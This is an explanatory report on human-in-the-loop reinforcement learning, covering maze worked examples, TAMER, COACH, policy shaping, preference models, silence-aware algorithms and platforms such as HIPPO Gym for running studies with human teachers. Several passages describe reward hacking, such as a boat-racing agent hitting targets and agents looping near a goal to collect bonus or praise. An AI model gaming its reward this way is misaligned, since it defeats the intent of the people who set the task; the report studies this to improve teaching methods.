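# Platforms for human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning and the case for studying human teachers

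## What is human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, and why would anyone study the teacher?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and finding out which ones lead to a high numerical score, without being told which action is right. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person helps the agent, for instance by demonstrating the task, marking good and bad moves, or choosing the better of two attempts. Researchers have built such systems for more than twenty years, for game characters, simulated and real robots and, most visibly, language models.

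Most of this work measures how well the agent learns, and experimenters often replace the human teacher with a program. Whether the program is a good enough substitute depends on what they want to know.

### An agent in a maze

A small maze in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, reproduced in the course notes *Planning, Learning & Acting* (2019), has 47 open squares. Each square is a *state*, a situation the agent can be in, and in every state the agent has four *actions*: up, down, left and right. An action moves the agent to the neighbouring square unless an obstacle or the edge of the maze blocks the way, in which case the agent stays put. The *environment reward*, the score built into the task, is 1 for entering the goal and 0 for every other move. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the start and a new *episode* begins. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state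 is its *policy*.

Rewards count for less the later they come. The *discounted return* from time t is the sum

G(t) = r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + γ² r(t+3) + …

where r is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ is 0.95 in this maze. A policy that reaches the goal in 20 moves has a return of 0.95¹⁹, about 0.38, from the start. One that wanders for 100 moves has a return of about 0.006. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

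Many algorithms get there through the *action value* Q(s,a), the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Q-learning, one of the simplest, keeps a table of these values, aims at those of the best policy, and corrects one entry after each move:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here s′ is the new square, the maximum is over the four actions available there, and α, the step size, is 0.1. All entries start at 0, so in the first episode the agent has no information to guide it and wanders for about 1,700 moves. Every move but the last leaves the table at 0, because the reward and the next square's value are both 0. The last move raises a single entry to 0.1. In the second episode, a neighbouring square can gain 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.0095. Value spreads back from the goal in this way, and the agent needs about 25 episodes to learn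 a near-best route through a maze that most people could solve at a glance.

### Why bring in a person?

Slow learning is a bigger problem on larger tasks. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (Taylor, Nissen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of OpenAI Five, which trained on 180 years of simulated play of the video game Dota 2 per day. A physical robot cannot practise on that scale, because each attempt takes time and wears the machine down.

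Agents can also learn faster without a teacher. In the same maze, an agent that remembers its moves and rehearses 50 of them after every real one learns in about three episodes without help. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that better algorithms may be the wiser long-term investment, since they benefit from every improvement in computing. They argue that outside help lets agents solve hard problems now. That argument probably weakens as computing gets cheaper.

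More computing does not fix the trouble with hand-written rewards. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes an agent that steered a boat in a race. The agent could earn the most reward by hitting special targets along the track, so it learned to do that instead of heading for the finish. The same thing happens in the maze if the designer tries to help by adding a bonus of 0.2 for every move that brings the agent nearer to the goal. From the square next to the goal, stepping in earns 1.2 and ends the episode. Stepping back and returning repeatedly earns 0.2 on every second move, for a discounted total of about 1.95, so the best policy never enters the goal. More training only makes the agent better at moving back and forth outside it, whereas a person watching would notice the problem within a minute.

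### What a teacher can do

The maze is shown on a screen, with the agent as a dot. The teacher can use the keyboard to move the dot from start to goal. The recording, a list of squares with the move made in each, is a *demonstration*. Or the teacher can leave the agent in control and press "good" or "bad" as it moves, which is *evaluative feedback*. By the time the teacher reacts to a wrong turn, the dot may be two squares further on, so the algorithm has to infer which move the teacher was judging.

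In *action advice*, the teacher suggests what to do in the current state, such as going left at a junction. In a *preference*, the teacher watches two short stretches of the agent's wandering and picks the better one. A *curriculum* is a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks. The teacher might start the dot one square from the goal, then three squares away, then on the far side of the maze. Because value spreads backwards from the goal, starting nearby spares the agent the 1,700 blind moves.

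Arzate Cruz and Igarashi classify methods by where the teacher's help enters the algorithm. The same advice, "left", can add to the reward for going left, change the policy directly, make the agent try left more often while it explores, or raise the entry for left in the value table.

Of these forms, demonstrations and action advice require a teacher who knows the right action. A teacher who doesn't know it can still give good-or-bad feedback, but that carries little information. *CueLearner* (2025) proposes a middle option, relative feedback, in which the teacher indicates how an action should change ("further left") without having to name the best one. The paper claims that this form is both easy to use and informative, which depends on the people teaching as well as the algorithm.

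Taylor and colleagues set five goals for a system of this kind:

1. The agent should learn better than it would without a teacher.
2. A poor teacher should not harm the agent's final performance.
3. The mental load or stress on a human teacher should be as small as possible.
4. The agent should need as little advice as possible.
5. The agent should make the best use of whatever advice it gets.

In theory, a poor teacher's advice leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the advice eventually stops. A teacher who sends the dot the long way round for 50 episodes wastes those episodes but does not change which route is shortest, though this doesn't guarantee that the agent will then find it quickly. The goals of using less advice and reducing the teacher's mental load can also conflict. One demonstration is less advice than fifty button presses, yet it may be harder to give. An experimenter can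 count pieces of advice from any teacher, but needs human teachers to study mental load.

### Three minutes of soccer

Taylor and colleagues recall that three minutes of human guidance once saved an agent seven hours of learning in simulated soccer. The experiment comes from the 2011 paper *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Human Demonstrations of Varying Ability*, in which Taylor, Suay and Chernova introduced a method called Human-Agent Transfer.

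In their task, Keepaway, three simulated players try to keep the ball inside a 20-metre square while two opponents chase it. The player with the ball can hold it, pass to the nearer teammate or pass to the further one, and the reward grows for as long as the ball stays in play. A teacher played 20 episodes from the keyboard in less than three minutes. A rule-learning program reduced the recording to four if-then rules that matched the teacher's choices with over 87% accuracy. The agents then learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the rules to bias their choices. In the fastest version, an agent followed the rules with a probability that shrank over time, so it relied on the teacher early and on its own value estimates later.

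Without a demonstration, the agents needed 13.5 hours of play before their episodes averaged 14 seconds, compared with 7.9 hours with one, a saving of 5.6 hours, not seven. A shorter account by Taylor, Suay and Chernova, *Using Human Demonstrations to Improve Reinforcement Learning*, gives the same two figures. These are simulator hours, and thirty of them took about two and a half hours of processor time, so the teacher's three minutes saved a little under half an hour of computing. The demonstration sped up learning more than it improved skill. After 30 simulator hours, the unaided agents averaged 14.3 seconds and the aided ones 15.2, which was not a significant difference.

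The result still matters because the agents ended up performing much better than the teacher, whose own episodes averaged 10.4 seconds. When the researchers handicapped a teacher by running the game at five times normal speed, the demonstrations got much worse, but the agents still learned faster than they did without any.

The experiment had three teachers. One had researched Keepaway for years, one was new to it but practised about 100 games, and one was an expert in learning from demonstration who practised ten. All three helped, but the veteran helped least. Agents earned a total reward of 411 over the whole run with the veteran's demonstrations, 423 and 424 with those of the other two, and 380 with no teacher. Only the second teacher's demonstrations gave agents a large head start, and the researchers list the reason as an open question. They limit their claims of significance to the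 three people they tested. Three teachers are enough to show that a method can work with human input, but too few to show much about what makes a good teacher.

Later work moved to real robots. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained robot arms on jobs such as fitting a timing belt and assembling parts of a computer. An operator gave about 20 to 30 demonstrations, then took over the controls whenever the arm needed correcting. Success rates were near perfect after one to two and a half hours. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that the 2024 system reached a success rate of 10% on a different assembly task after 140 minutes, while a newer method reached 62.5% in 122 minutes. The tasks differ between the two papers, and presumably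 the operators do too, so these numbers can't show how much of the gap between the 2024 system's two results is due to the operator.

Some engineers would rather do without the operator. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu et al. (2026) call constant supervision a "human bottleneck", citing fatigue, delay and cost, and aim to need only a single demonstration. If they succeed widely, the teacher's role will shrink, but somebody will still have to give that demonstration, and the robot's learning will depend heavily on it.

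### People in every phase

Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, argues that people are in the loop long before any teaching starts. He divides a project into five phases. In problem identification, someone judges that reinforcement learning suits the problem and is worth the money. In formulation, someone picks the states, the actions and the reward. For the maze, someone decided that the agent would observe squares rather than a camera image, and that only reaching the goal would earn a reward. In the learning phase, people choose the algorithm, decide whether to build a simulator and set the computing budget. In deployment, someone has to judge whether the agent is fit to act in the world, and notice when a policy with a high reward does something useless, such as riding a bicycle in circles. In maintenance, the agent may have to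 learn again because the system or the needs of the business have changed.

Taylor classes demonstrations, feedback and advice as "human-accelerated learning". He numbers it 3′, beside the learning phase, to separate the help people could give from the decisions they must make. He sees a role for every kind of person on his list, from machine-learning specialists to laypeople, only in this part of the life cycle.

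This is hard to dispute as a reply to the view that reward is enough for intelligence, but it is also rather thin. People write the reward functions, so every project involves people, and Taylor expects some readers to find his questions obvious. The more useful point is that much of the human contribution lies outside experiments in which a teacher presses buttons. For example, studying people also means asking whether an expert in running a factory can express the factory's aims in a reward function. Taylor concedes that such questions are hard to benchmark and suggests case studies.

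Training language models on human preferences belongs to the same family. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method from TAMER, an early system in which people scored an agent's actions, through a 2017 experiment in which people chose between clips of agents playing Atari games, to ChatGPT. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a *reward model* that predicts them, and finally use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. A prompt takes the place of the starting square, and a whole answer counts as one action. The score comes from the reward model instead of a goal square, so mistakes in people's preferences, or in how the reward model predicts them, become part of what the language model is trained to maximize.

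### Which claims need people?

We can test whether an agent in the maze finds the goal sooner with correct advice on every tenth move than on its own without involving people, because a program that knows the shortest route can give the advice. But we need human participants to test whether people will give correct advice that often, keep it up for an hour, and prefer doing so to pressing "good" and "bad". Many published claims mix these two kinds, and the question throughout this report is which claims about teaching agents need human participants.

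The robotics paper *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (October 2026) carefully separates evidence about the learning method from evidence about usability. One operator recorded demonstrations in virtual reality during a single 60-minute session. Agents that retrained on them reached average success rates of 83 to 100%, even when the demonstrations did not reach the goal. The operator also rated the work, giving effort the highest score, but the researchers note that general claims about usability would require a study with several operators.

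Researchers have rarely considered other claims about people. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) observes that researchers ask how agents can learn from people more often than they ask whether people can tell if their feedback improved the policy. Taylor and colleagues admit that many studies, including some of their own, used partly trained agents in place of human teachers, and that nobody knew how the two differed. They released HIPPO Gym, software for running experiments with human teachers over the web, so that more researchers could study the difference.

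## What do learning algorithms assume about the person giving feedback?

When the dot in the maze turns left at a junction and the teacher presses "good", the learning algorithm receives a number, such as +1, and has to change the agent's policy in response. The right change depends on why the teacher pressed the key. The teacher may be rewarding the move itself, judging where it will lead, signalling that the agent is doing better than before, or pressing the key by accident. The designer has to choose an interpretation before the teaching starts, so every such algorithm includes assumptions about the teacher. People may not behave as the algorithm assumes, and testing it with a simulated teacher that follows the same assumptions cannot reveal this.

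### Praise as income

The simplest method keeps the Q-learning update but replaces the environment reward, r, with the teacher's signal, h. The agent then learns to maximise the discounted total of praise. This works if the behaviour the teacher wants also earns the most praise in the long run, but that condition can fail even when every signal is correct. Suppose the teacher presses "good", worth 1, for every move towards the goal and ignores moves away from it. The agent then earns most by moving back and forth outside the goal, as it would with the designer's bonus for getting nearer. The teacher could prevent this by punishing every backward step at least 85% as strongly as they praise each forward one.

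Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the positive circuits problem. Of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 had given more praise than punishment in total. Knox and Stone then trained new agents on models of the feedback from each of the 19 people who had taught the car, using different discount factors (γ). With γ = 1, which makes distant praise count as much as immediate praise, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, with the car failing to reach the top in the 400 steps allowed. With γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet for every model, the agent collected more predicted praise with γ = 1 than with γ = 0, where only the next signal counts, even though it did worse at the task.

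Knox and Stone point out that the 19 people had originally taught agents that took only immediate praise into account, and that they might have taught a more far-sighted agent differently. Still, five of the six earlier systems Knox and Stone list, excluding their own, used a γ between 0.7 and 0.9, which is low for the field. Another remedy is to let the task continue after the agent reaches the goal. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports that far-sighted agents learned well from people when the task continued in this way.

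There is also a theoretical argument for adding up feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, show that if a teacher always gives 1 for the intended action and 0 for any other, the policy with the largest total is the intended one. But they sum the feedback over a run that never ends, so their argument doesn't cover an agent whose run through a maze ends at the goal.

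### TAMER: a verdict on each move

*Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a method that doesn't sum future rewards. It assumes that a person judging a move has already considered where the move leads. A chess teacher, for example, winces at a bad move without waiting for checkmate. Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents*, liken such feedback to "a trivially delayed, noisy sample of expected return". If they are right, the agent doesn't need to look ahead, because the teacher already has.

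TAMER therefore treats each signal as a label on a state and an action, and fits a model Ĥ that predicts the label. In the linear version that Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, write out, the prediction and its update are

Ĥ(s,a) = w · Φ(s,a)

w ← w + α [ h − Ĥ(s,a) ] Φ(s,a)

Φ(s,a) is a list of numbers describing the state and action, and w is a list of weights. If the teacher's signal is higher than the prediction, the weights shift to raise the prediction. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

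When actions come slowly, as in Tetris, a key press clearly refers to the last one. When they come quickly, TAMER has to allow for the teacher's reaction time. It shares each signal among recent actions according to the probability that the teacher was responding to each:

credit for an action = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over the time that the action occupied

where f is the assumed distribution of the delay. Knox and colleagues suggest a gamma distribution, a lopsided hump with a long tail, because it resembles the reaction times in a 1984 psychology experiment on visual search. A simpler version spreads credit evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the key press. An agent that moves every 0.2 seconds would then give a third of the credit to each of three moves. A teacher who hesitates for two seconds would be marking the wrong moves entirely.

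In Tetris, TAMER agents trained by people cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game, when the unaided methods in the comparison cleared five lines or none. The TAMER agents learned faster, but the best unaided methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

TAMER has little to learn from if teachers reward only immediate results. In the maze, a teacher who copied the environment reward would press "good" only when the dot entered the goal. Everywhere else the predictions would stay at 0, so the agent would have no basis for choosing a direction. In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, Shah and colleagues found that TAMER did poorly with this kind of feedback, although they cite behavioural evidence that people don't usually teach this way.

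A more likely failure occurs when teachers change how strongly they respond. Suppose a teacher has praised an agent heavily for staying still, so the model predicts feedback of 4.0 for staying and 3.8 for moving forward. The agent stays, and the teacher gives it a mild +1. With a step size of 0.1, the prediction for staying falls to 4.0 + 0.1 × (1 − 4.0) = 3.7. This is below the 3.8 for moving forward, so praise for staying has caused the agent to move. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) produced this effect on a real robot in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

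Knox and colleagues had expected teachers' standards to change and recommended models that give more weight to recent signals. This weighting helps a model keep up with those changes, but it doesn't distinguish a teacher who has raised the standard from one who no longer likes the action. They set out six conjectures about human teachers in their paper, including the ones on foresight, delay and changing standards, and state that none had been tested experimentally.

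### COACH: praise for improvement

MacGlashan and colleagues start from a different theory, in which a teacher praises an action for being better than what the agent usually does. The mathematical name for this difference is the *advantage*:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The advantage of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q(s,a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the average return from following that policy from the start. Suppose Q is 0.8 for going left at a junction and 0.4 for going right. If the agent picks each half the time, V is 0.6 and the advantage of left is 0.2. Once it goes left nine times in ten, V is 0.76 and the advantage of left is only 0.04. When it always goes left, the advantage is 0. A teacher whose feedback matches the advantage therefore praises a good action less as the agent learns it, and stops once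 the agent always takes it.

Their algorithm, COACH, uses the teacher's signal f directly as an estimate of the advantage:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

θ stands for the numbers that define the policy, π(s,a) is the probability of choosing a in state s, and ∇π(s,a) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. Any praise therefore makes the action more likely, even mild praise, and silence changes nothing. If the signal does equal the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it.

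Earlier studies had found that people give less feedback as training goes on, which fits the theory but could also be explained by boredom. To separate the two explanations, MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones. After each step, participants moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (praise). The dog was scripted to walk a bad, an acceptable or a good route for two episodes, depending on the group, and the acceptable route in the third. The average response to the first step of the third episode was 9.8 in the group that had seen the bad route, −18.3 in the group that had seen the acceptable one and −10.8 in the group that had seen the good one.

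The same step therefore earned praise from people who had seen the dog do worse and punishment from the others. This is strong evidence against treating feedback as a fixed label, but weaker evidence that feedback equals the advantage. A dog that repeats what it always does has an advantage of 0, so the group that saw the acceptable route three times should have given feedback of about 0. They punished the dog instead, perhaps because it failed to improve. The group that saw the dog get worse also didn't punish it more harshly than the group that saw no change.

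COACH also worked on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. A person trained it in five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed on the two that involved building one skill on another. However, the teacher was one of the researchers and deliberately used strategies that COACH handles well, so the comparison is weak evidence of what other people would achieve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended COACH to learn from raw images in Minecraft, still assumed that human feedback can serve as an unbiased estimate of the advantage.

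Shah and colleagues argue that the original COACH can settle on the wrong policy if a teacher uses a different feedback scheme, because it ignores the discount factor, γ. In their example, going right gives a reward of 10 immediately, while going left gives 4 and then 10. Left is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and always goes left. Their revised version, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. They prove that it converges whether the teacher gives immediate rewards, right-or-wrong marks or advantages, as long as the teacher applies the scheme consistently. Their experiments involved no people, so it is still unknown whether human teachers are that consistent.

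### Policy shaping: a vote of known reliability

Policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, ignores how strongly the teacher responds and counts votes. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, give the formula:

P(good) = Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

C is the probability that any one judgement is correct, and d is the number of positive judgements of an action in a given state minus the number of negative ones. If C is 0.7 and an action has two more positive judgements than negative, the probability that it is good is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. With one more negative than positive, it is 0.30. The agent multiplies each action's probability of being good by the probability that Q-learning would give it from the environment reward alone, then rescales the products to add up to 1.

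The formula can be badly wrong if C is set too high. Suppose the teacher is guessing, so the true C is 0.5, but the algorithm uses 0.7. After ten judgements of an action, the positives and negatives balance only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, d is at least 2 in either direction, and the formula gives at least 84% confidence that the action is good or that it is bad. About a third of the time, d is at least 4 in either direction and the confidence is about 97% or higher. More feedback makes this worse. After 100 guesses, d is typically about 8 in either direction, which gives 99.9% confidence. With C correctly set to 0.5, the formula would return 0.5 for every value of d, and the agent would ignore the teacher.

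This false confidence can override what the agent has learned for itself. Suppose Q-learning gives the better of two actions a probability of 0.9. If guesswork has left that action with d = −4 and the other with d = 0, the agent chooses the better action only 37% of the time.

The formula also treats judgements as independent of one another. A teacher who wrongly thinks the left corridor is a dead end will probably say so every time. Ten such judgements reflect one mistake, but the formula counts them as ten pieces of evidence. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They chose 0.7 to represent a flawed but useful teacher. They later tested the method with 26 people, whereas Griffith and colleagues had used only a simulated teacher.

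### Preferences: choosing the larger sum

A teacher who compares two clips of behaviour gives no score at all, so the algorithm has to work out which rewards would explain the choice. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed in the 1950s to rank items from paired comparisons:

P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the rewards in each clip, according to the reward function the algorithm is learning. If the sums are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance of choosing either clip. If the first is larger by 1, the chance of choosing it is 73%, and if it is larger by 3, 95%. When the reward is a weighted sum of features and the teacher picks the first clip, the update is

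w ← w + α [ 1 − P(first clip preferred) ] (Φ₁ − Φ₂)

where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the total features of each clip. A choice that the model already expected changes the weights very little, and a surprising one changes them a lot. An agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning from the fitted reward. Developers commonly fit the reward models for language models in the same way, with whole answers in place of clips.

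The model assumes that people respond to the total reward in a clip, however that reward is distributed within it. Suppose the dot in the maze heads for the goal in one clip and away from it in another, without reaching it in either. The environment reward is 0 throughout both clips, so a teacher who compared totals would choose at random. A real teacher would almost certainly choose the clip in which the dot heads for the goal. The algorithm can fit that choice only by assigning reward to the approach itself, which risks creating another loop outside the goal. A rival model, in which people judge how far behaviour falls short of the best available, handles this case better.

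When an algorithm pools choices from several people, it can't distinguish teachers who disagree about aims from teachers who are nearly indifferent, unless it also tracks who made each choice. If 60% of teachers firmly prefer one clip and 40% firmly prefer the other, the model fits a reward difference of about 0.4. It would fit the same difference if every teacher found the clips almost equally good and chose with some randomness.

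### What does silence mean?

Teachers often give no feedback on an action. COACH makes no change when this happens, and the original form of policy shaping counts only the judgements the teacher gives. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that silence carries information, and that its meaning depends on the teacher's habits. Some dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and ignore mistakes, so a dog that gets nothing has probably done something wrong. If a trainer only scolds, silence probably means the dog has behaved well.

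Their model describes a teacher with three numbers. The teacher misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after judging an action right with probability μ₊, and stays silent after judging it wrong with probability μ₋. The chances of silence are then

P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε) μ₊ + ε μ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = ε μ₊ + (1 − ε) μ₋

A teacher who mostly gives praise might have μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. Silence then follows 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones. If an action initially had an even chance of being right, one silence reduces that chance to 14%. For a teacher who mostly punishes, with μ₊ and μ₋ swapped, the same silence raises it to 86%. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence carries no information.

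SABL, the first of the two algorithms, uses fixed values for these numbers. For each situation, it tracks the probability that each action is the one the teacher wants. After each response, it multiplies each action's probability by the chance of getting that response if the teacher wanted that action, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one.

The second, I-SABL, infers the teacher's habits during training. Clear praise and punishment reveal the right action in some situations, and the algorithm can then check whether the teacher's silences in those situations followed right or wrong actions. It considers all values of μ₊ and μ₋, weights them by how well they explain the record so far, and chooses in each situation the action with the highest

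k (n₊ − n₋) + b n₀

where n₊, n₋ and n₀ count the times that praise, punishment and silence followed the action. The weight k is positive. The weight b is negative if silence seems to mean disapproval and positive if it seems to mean approval. The algorithm recalculates both weights and the policy in turn until the policy stops changing.

Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms on volunteers, some of them from online dog-training communities. Each participant taught an animated dog to run towards a rat, which appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the screen. In the first study, 126 people took part and 71 finished training at least one dog. SABL learned a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions. Two algorithms that treat feedback as numbers and average it, one ignoring silence and the other scoring it as 0, did so in 17% and 19%.

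The conference version, *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues), reports that SABL ran with μ₊ and μ₋ both set to 0.1 in that study, so it learned nothing from silence either. Its advantage must have come from something else, perhaps from counting only the last key press after each move, which let people correct mistakes. The second study did test whether learning from silence helps. It had 43 participants, of whom 26 finished training at least one dog. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, and needed significantly fewer moves to get there. The two didn't differ significantly in how quickly they got half or three quarters of the policy right, presumably because I-SABL first needs some explicit feedback to infer the teacher's habits. In both studies, about four in ten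 participants never finished training a dog, and the analysis leaves out unfinished sessions.

The researchers also classified the teachers by whether they gave feedback more than half the time after right moves, and whether they did so after wrong ones. The table compares these volunteers with paid workers in the first three of eight follow-up studies on Mechanical Turk.

| Habit | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
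|---|---|---|
| Praises right moves and punishes wrong ones | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Mostly praises right moves | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Mostly punishes wrong moves | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Mostly silent | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

Recruiting dog trainers probably explains part of this large difference. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to rely on praise. The Mechanical Turk workers also earned a bonus if the agent did well, and the analysis excluded sessions in which the agent got less than half the policy right. An algorithm that interprets silence should therefore help much more with some groups of teachers than with others.

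Replacing the dog with a robot did not significantly change people's teaching habits. When the dog cried out after punishment, 24% of sessions relied mainly on praise, compared with 10% to 14% in the ordinary versions. Loftin and colleagues conclude that such features influenced how people taught, but their significance tests don't support this.

When people in these studies gave feedback, it was wrong 8.5% of the time among the volunteers and 3.4% in one of the Mechanical Turk studies. That corresponds to a C of about 0.92 to 0.97, far above the 0.7 in the policy-shaping example. But it is easy to see which way a dog should run to chase a rat. Teachers are likely to make more mistakes when the right action is less obvious, so designers can't assume that C will be the same for another task.

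In simulations, misreading a teacher's silence slowed learning or prevented it. On a 15-by-15 grid, with a programmed teacher who mostly gave praise, SABL needed an average of 65 steps to identify the right policy when it had the correct description of the teacher. I-SABL, which had to infer the description, needed 69. SABL needed 153 when it treated silence as uninformative, and it usually failed when it took silence for approval. The programmed teacher never changed its habits, but some human teachers did. One participant reported letting mistakes pass at first because the dog was new to the task, then punishing them later. Silence after a wrong move would have meant patience early on but an oversight later, and neither algorithm allows for such a change.

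### Which assumptions need data from people?

Simulations can show what happens to an algorithm when one of its assumptions fails. They can't show how often the assumption fails with real teachers, which requires data on the following points:

1. **Balance.** Whether people punish a step backwards as strongly as they praise a step forwards, and whether they adjust when an agent starts going in circles to collect praise.
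2. **Foresight.** Whether they judge a move by its immediate result or by where it will lead, including on tasks they don't fully understand.
3. **Timing.** How long they take to respond, and how much this varies between people and with the difficulty of the judgement.
4. **Standards.** Whether they give the same move the same mark throughout training, and whether less praise means higher standards or less attention.
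5. **Accuracy.** How often they are right in each part of a task, and whether they repeat the same mistakes.
6. **Comparison.** Whether they choose between clips by total reward, by how the clips end or by the quality of the decisions, and whether different people use the same criterion.
7. **Silence.** Whether it means approval, disapproval, uncertainty or distraction, and whether its meaning changes during a session.

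## How do the platforms work, and what is each designed for?

To find out how quickly teachers respond, or what their silence means, researchers have to put people in front of an agent and record what both do. Recruiting online gives researchers more participants, and a more varied group, than most laboratories could bring in. But participants use web browsers, which run JavaScript, while agents and environments usually run in Python on a server that may be on another continent. Since 2020, several research groups have released platforms that connect the browser to the server.

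### What a laboratory would otherwise build

Most Python environments follow the conventions of OpenAI Gym, a software library since succeeded by Gymnasium, and offer the same few functions. In the maze, "reset" puts the dot back at the start, "step" makes a move and returns the new square and the reward, and "render" draws the picture. An agent can call these functions millions of times with nobody watching, but a person needs a picture on a screen, buttons, instructions and a consent form. The researcher also needs a record that links each key press to what was on the screen at the time.

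Psychologists already have good tools for online experiments, such as jsPsych, which handle instructions and questionnaires. But *NiceWebRL* (Carvalho, Goddla and colleagues, 2025) points out that these tools don't help with agents and environments written in Python, so researchers often build their own websites.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested whether people could cope with small changes to Atari games that made trained agents fail. Their study website needed a Python web server, a messaging library, extra code around each game, an access token for every participant and computers rented from Amazon. On it, 128 people played the games for 40 to 45 minutes each. If they had been teaching an agent instead of playing, the site would also have had to send their responses to a learning algorithm during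 the game.

Laboratories still build their own sites. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) describes another such site, with different tools, built for a study of 19 people from the researchers' own institution. A shared platform saves much of this work. It may also make studies easier to compare, because home-made sites can differ in ways that papers don't report, such as how long a key press takes to reach the agent.

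### One session on HIPPO Gym

Taylor and colleagues designed HIPPO Gym for researchers who know Python but have never built a website. For example, one of these researchers might want people to train an agent on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill.

The researcher sends participants a link by email or through Mechanical Turk. The link ends with settings, including which project to load, who the participant is and where to find the server. Taylor's laboratory at the University of Alberta hosts the web page, and the researcher can change its buttons and appearance without writing browser code.

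A participant who follows the link sees a consent form and perhaps a questionnaire. Meanwhile, Amazon's cloud service starts a server for that one person and gives it a web address, which it needs for an encrypted connection. The page then opens a *websocket* to the server, a connection that stays open so that either side can send a message at any time. The server sends the page instructions for which buttons to show, along with the first picture of the car.

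The server and the participant's browser then exchange messages throughout the game. The server makes a move, draws the car and sends the picture. The participant clicks "good", the browser sends a short text message, and the researcher's code passes it to the learning algorithm. When the trial ends, the participant sees a thank-you page or goes on to another task. The server copies its data to long-term storage, and the system then deletes the server.

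If the participant closes the browser halfway through, a timer later deletes the server, so the researcher pays only while someone is taking part or for a short time afterwards. Taylor and colleagues mention copying the data from finished trials, but for abandoned trials they mention only deleting the server. Anyone planning a study should check whether data from abandoned trials is saved, because people who give up may teach differently from those who stay. In the dog-training studies by Loftin and colleagues, about four in ten participants never finished training a dog.

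A teacher on HIPPO Gym can steer the agent to give a demonstration, press "good" or "bad", or click on part of the picture, for instance to point out a mistake. The researcher can limit how much feedback the participant gives and show how much is left, to test whether people use scarce feedback well. The participant can also change the speed of the game, which is convenient for beginners but affects the learning algorithm. TAMER's simplest rule spreads the credit for a key press over three moves if the agent makes five moves a second, but over six moves if it makes ten. The researcher therefore needs a record of the speed throughout the session.

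The original release included working examples of TAMER and COACH, both on Mountain Car. It worked best in environments with a short list of possible actions. Environments with continuous controls, such as a steering angle, needed extra setup.

Taylor and colleagues gave up some speed for ease of use. They wrote the server in Python and its messages in JSON, a plain-text format, because researchers already know both. They acknowledge that this isn't the most efficient combination and that it limits how many people can use one server at once. Starting a separate server for each participant gets around the limit, but it ties the researcher to Amazon's services. A small study can run on a single desktop computer. Their stated aim was to support hundreds or thousands of participants, but the paper reports no study that tests this.

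The HIPPO Gym software package passes pictures and key presses between browser and server, records them, and leaves their use to the researcher. In 2021, the developers planned to add more games and algorithms and to let teachers rewind the game and comment on earlier moments. The package's page, HippoGym's *Human Input Parsing Platform for Openai Gym*, lists version 2.0.0a2, an early test release. Development evidently continued after the first version, but it is unclear whether anyone still maintains the platform.

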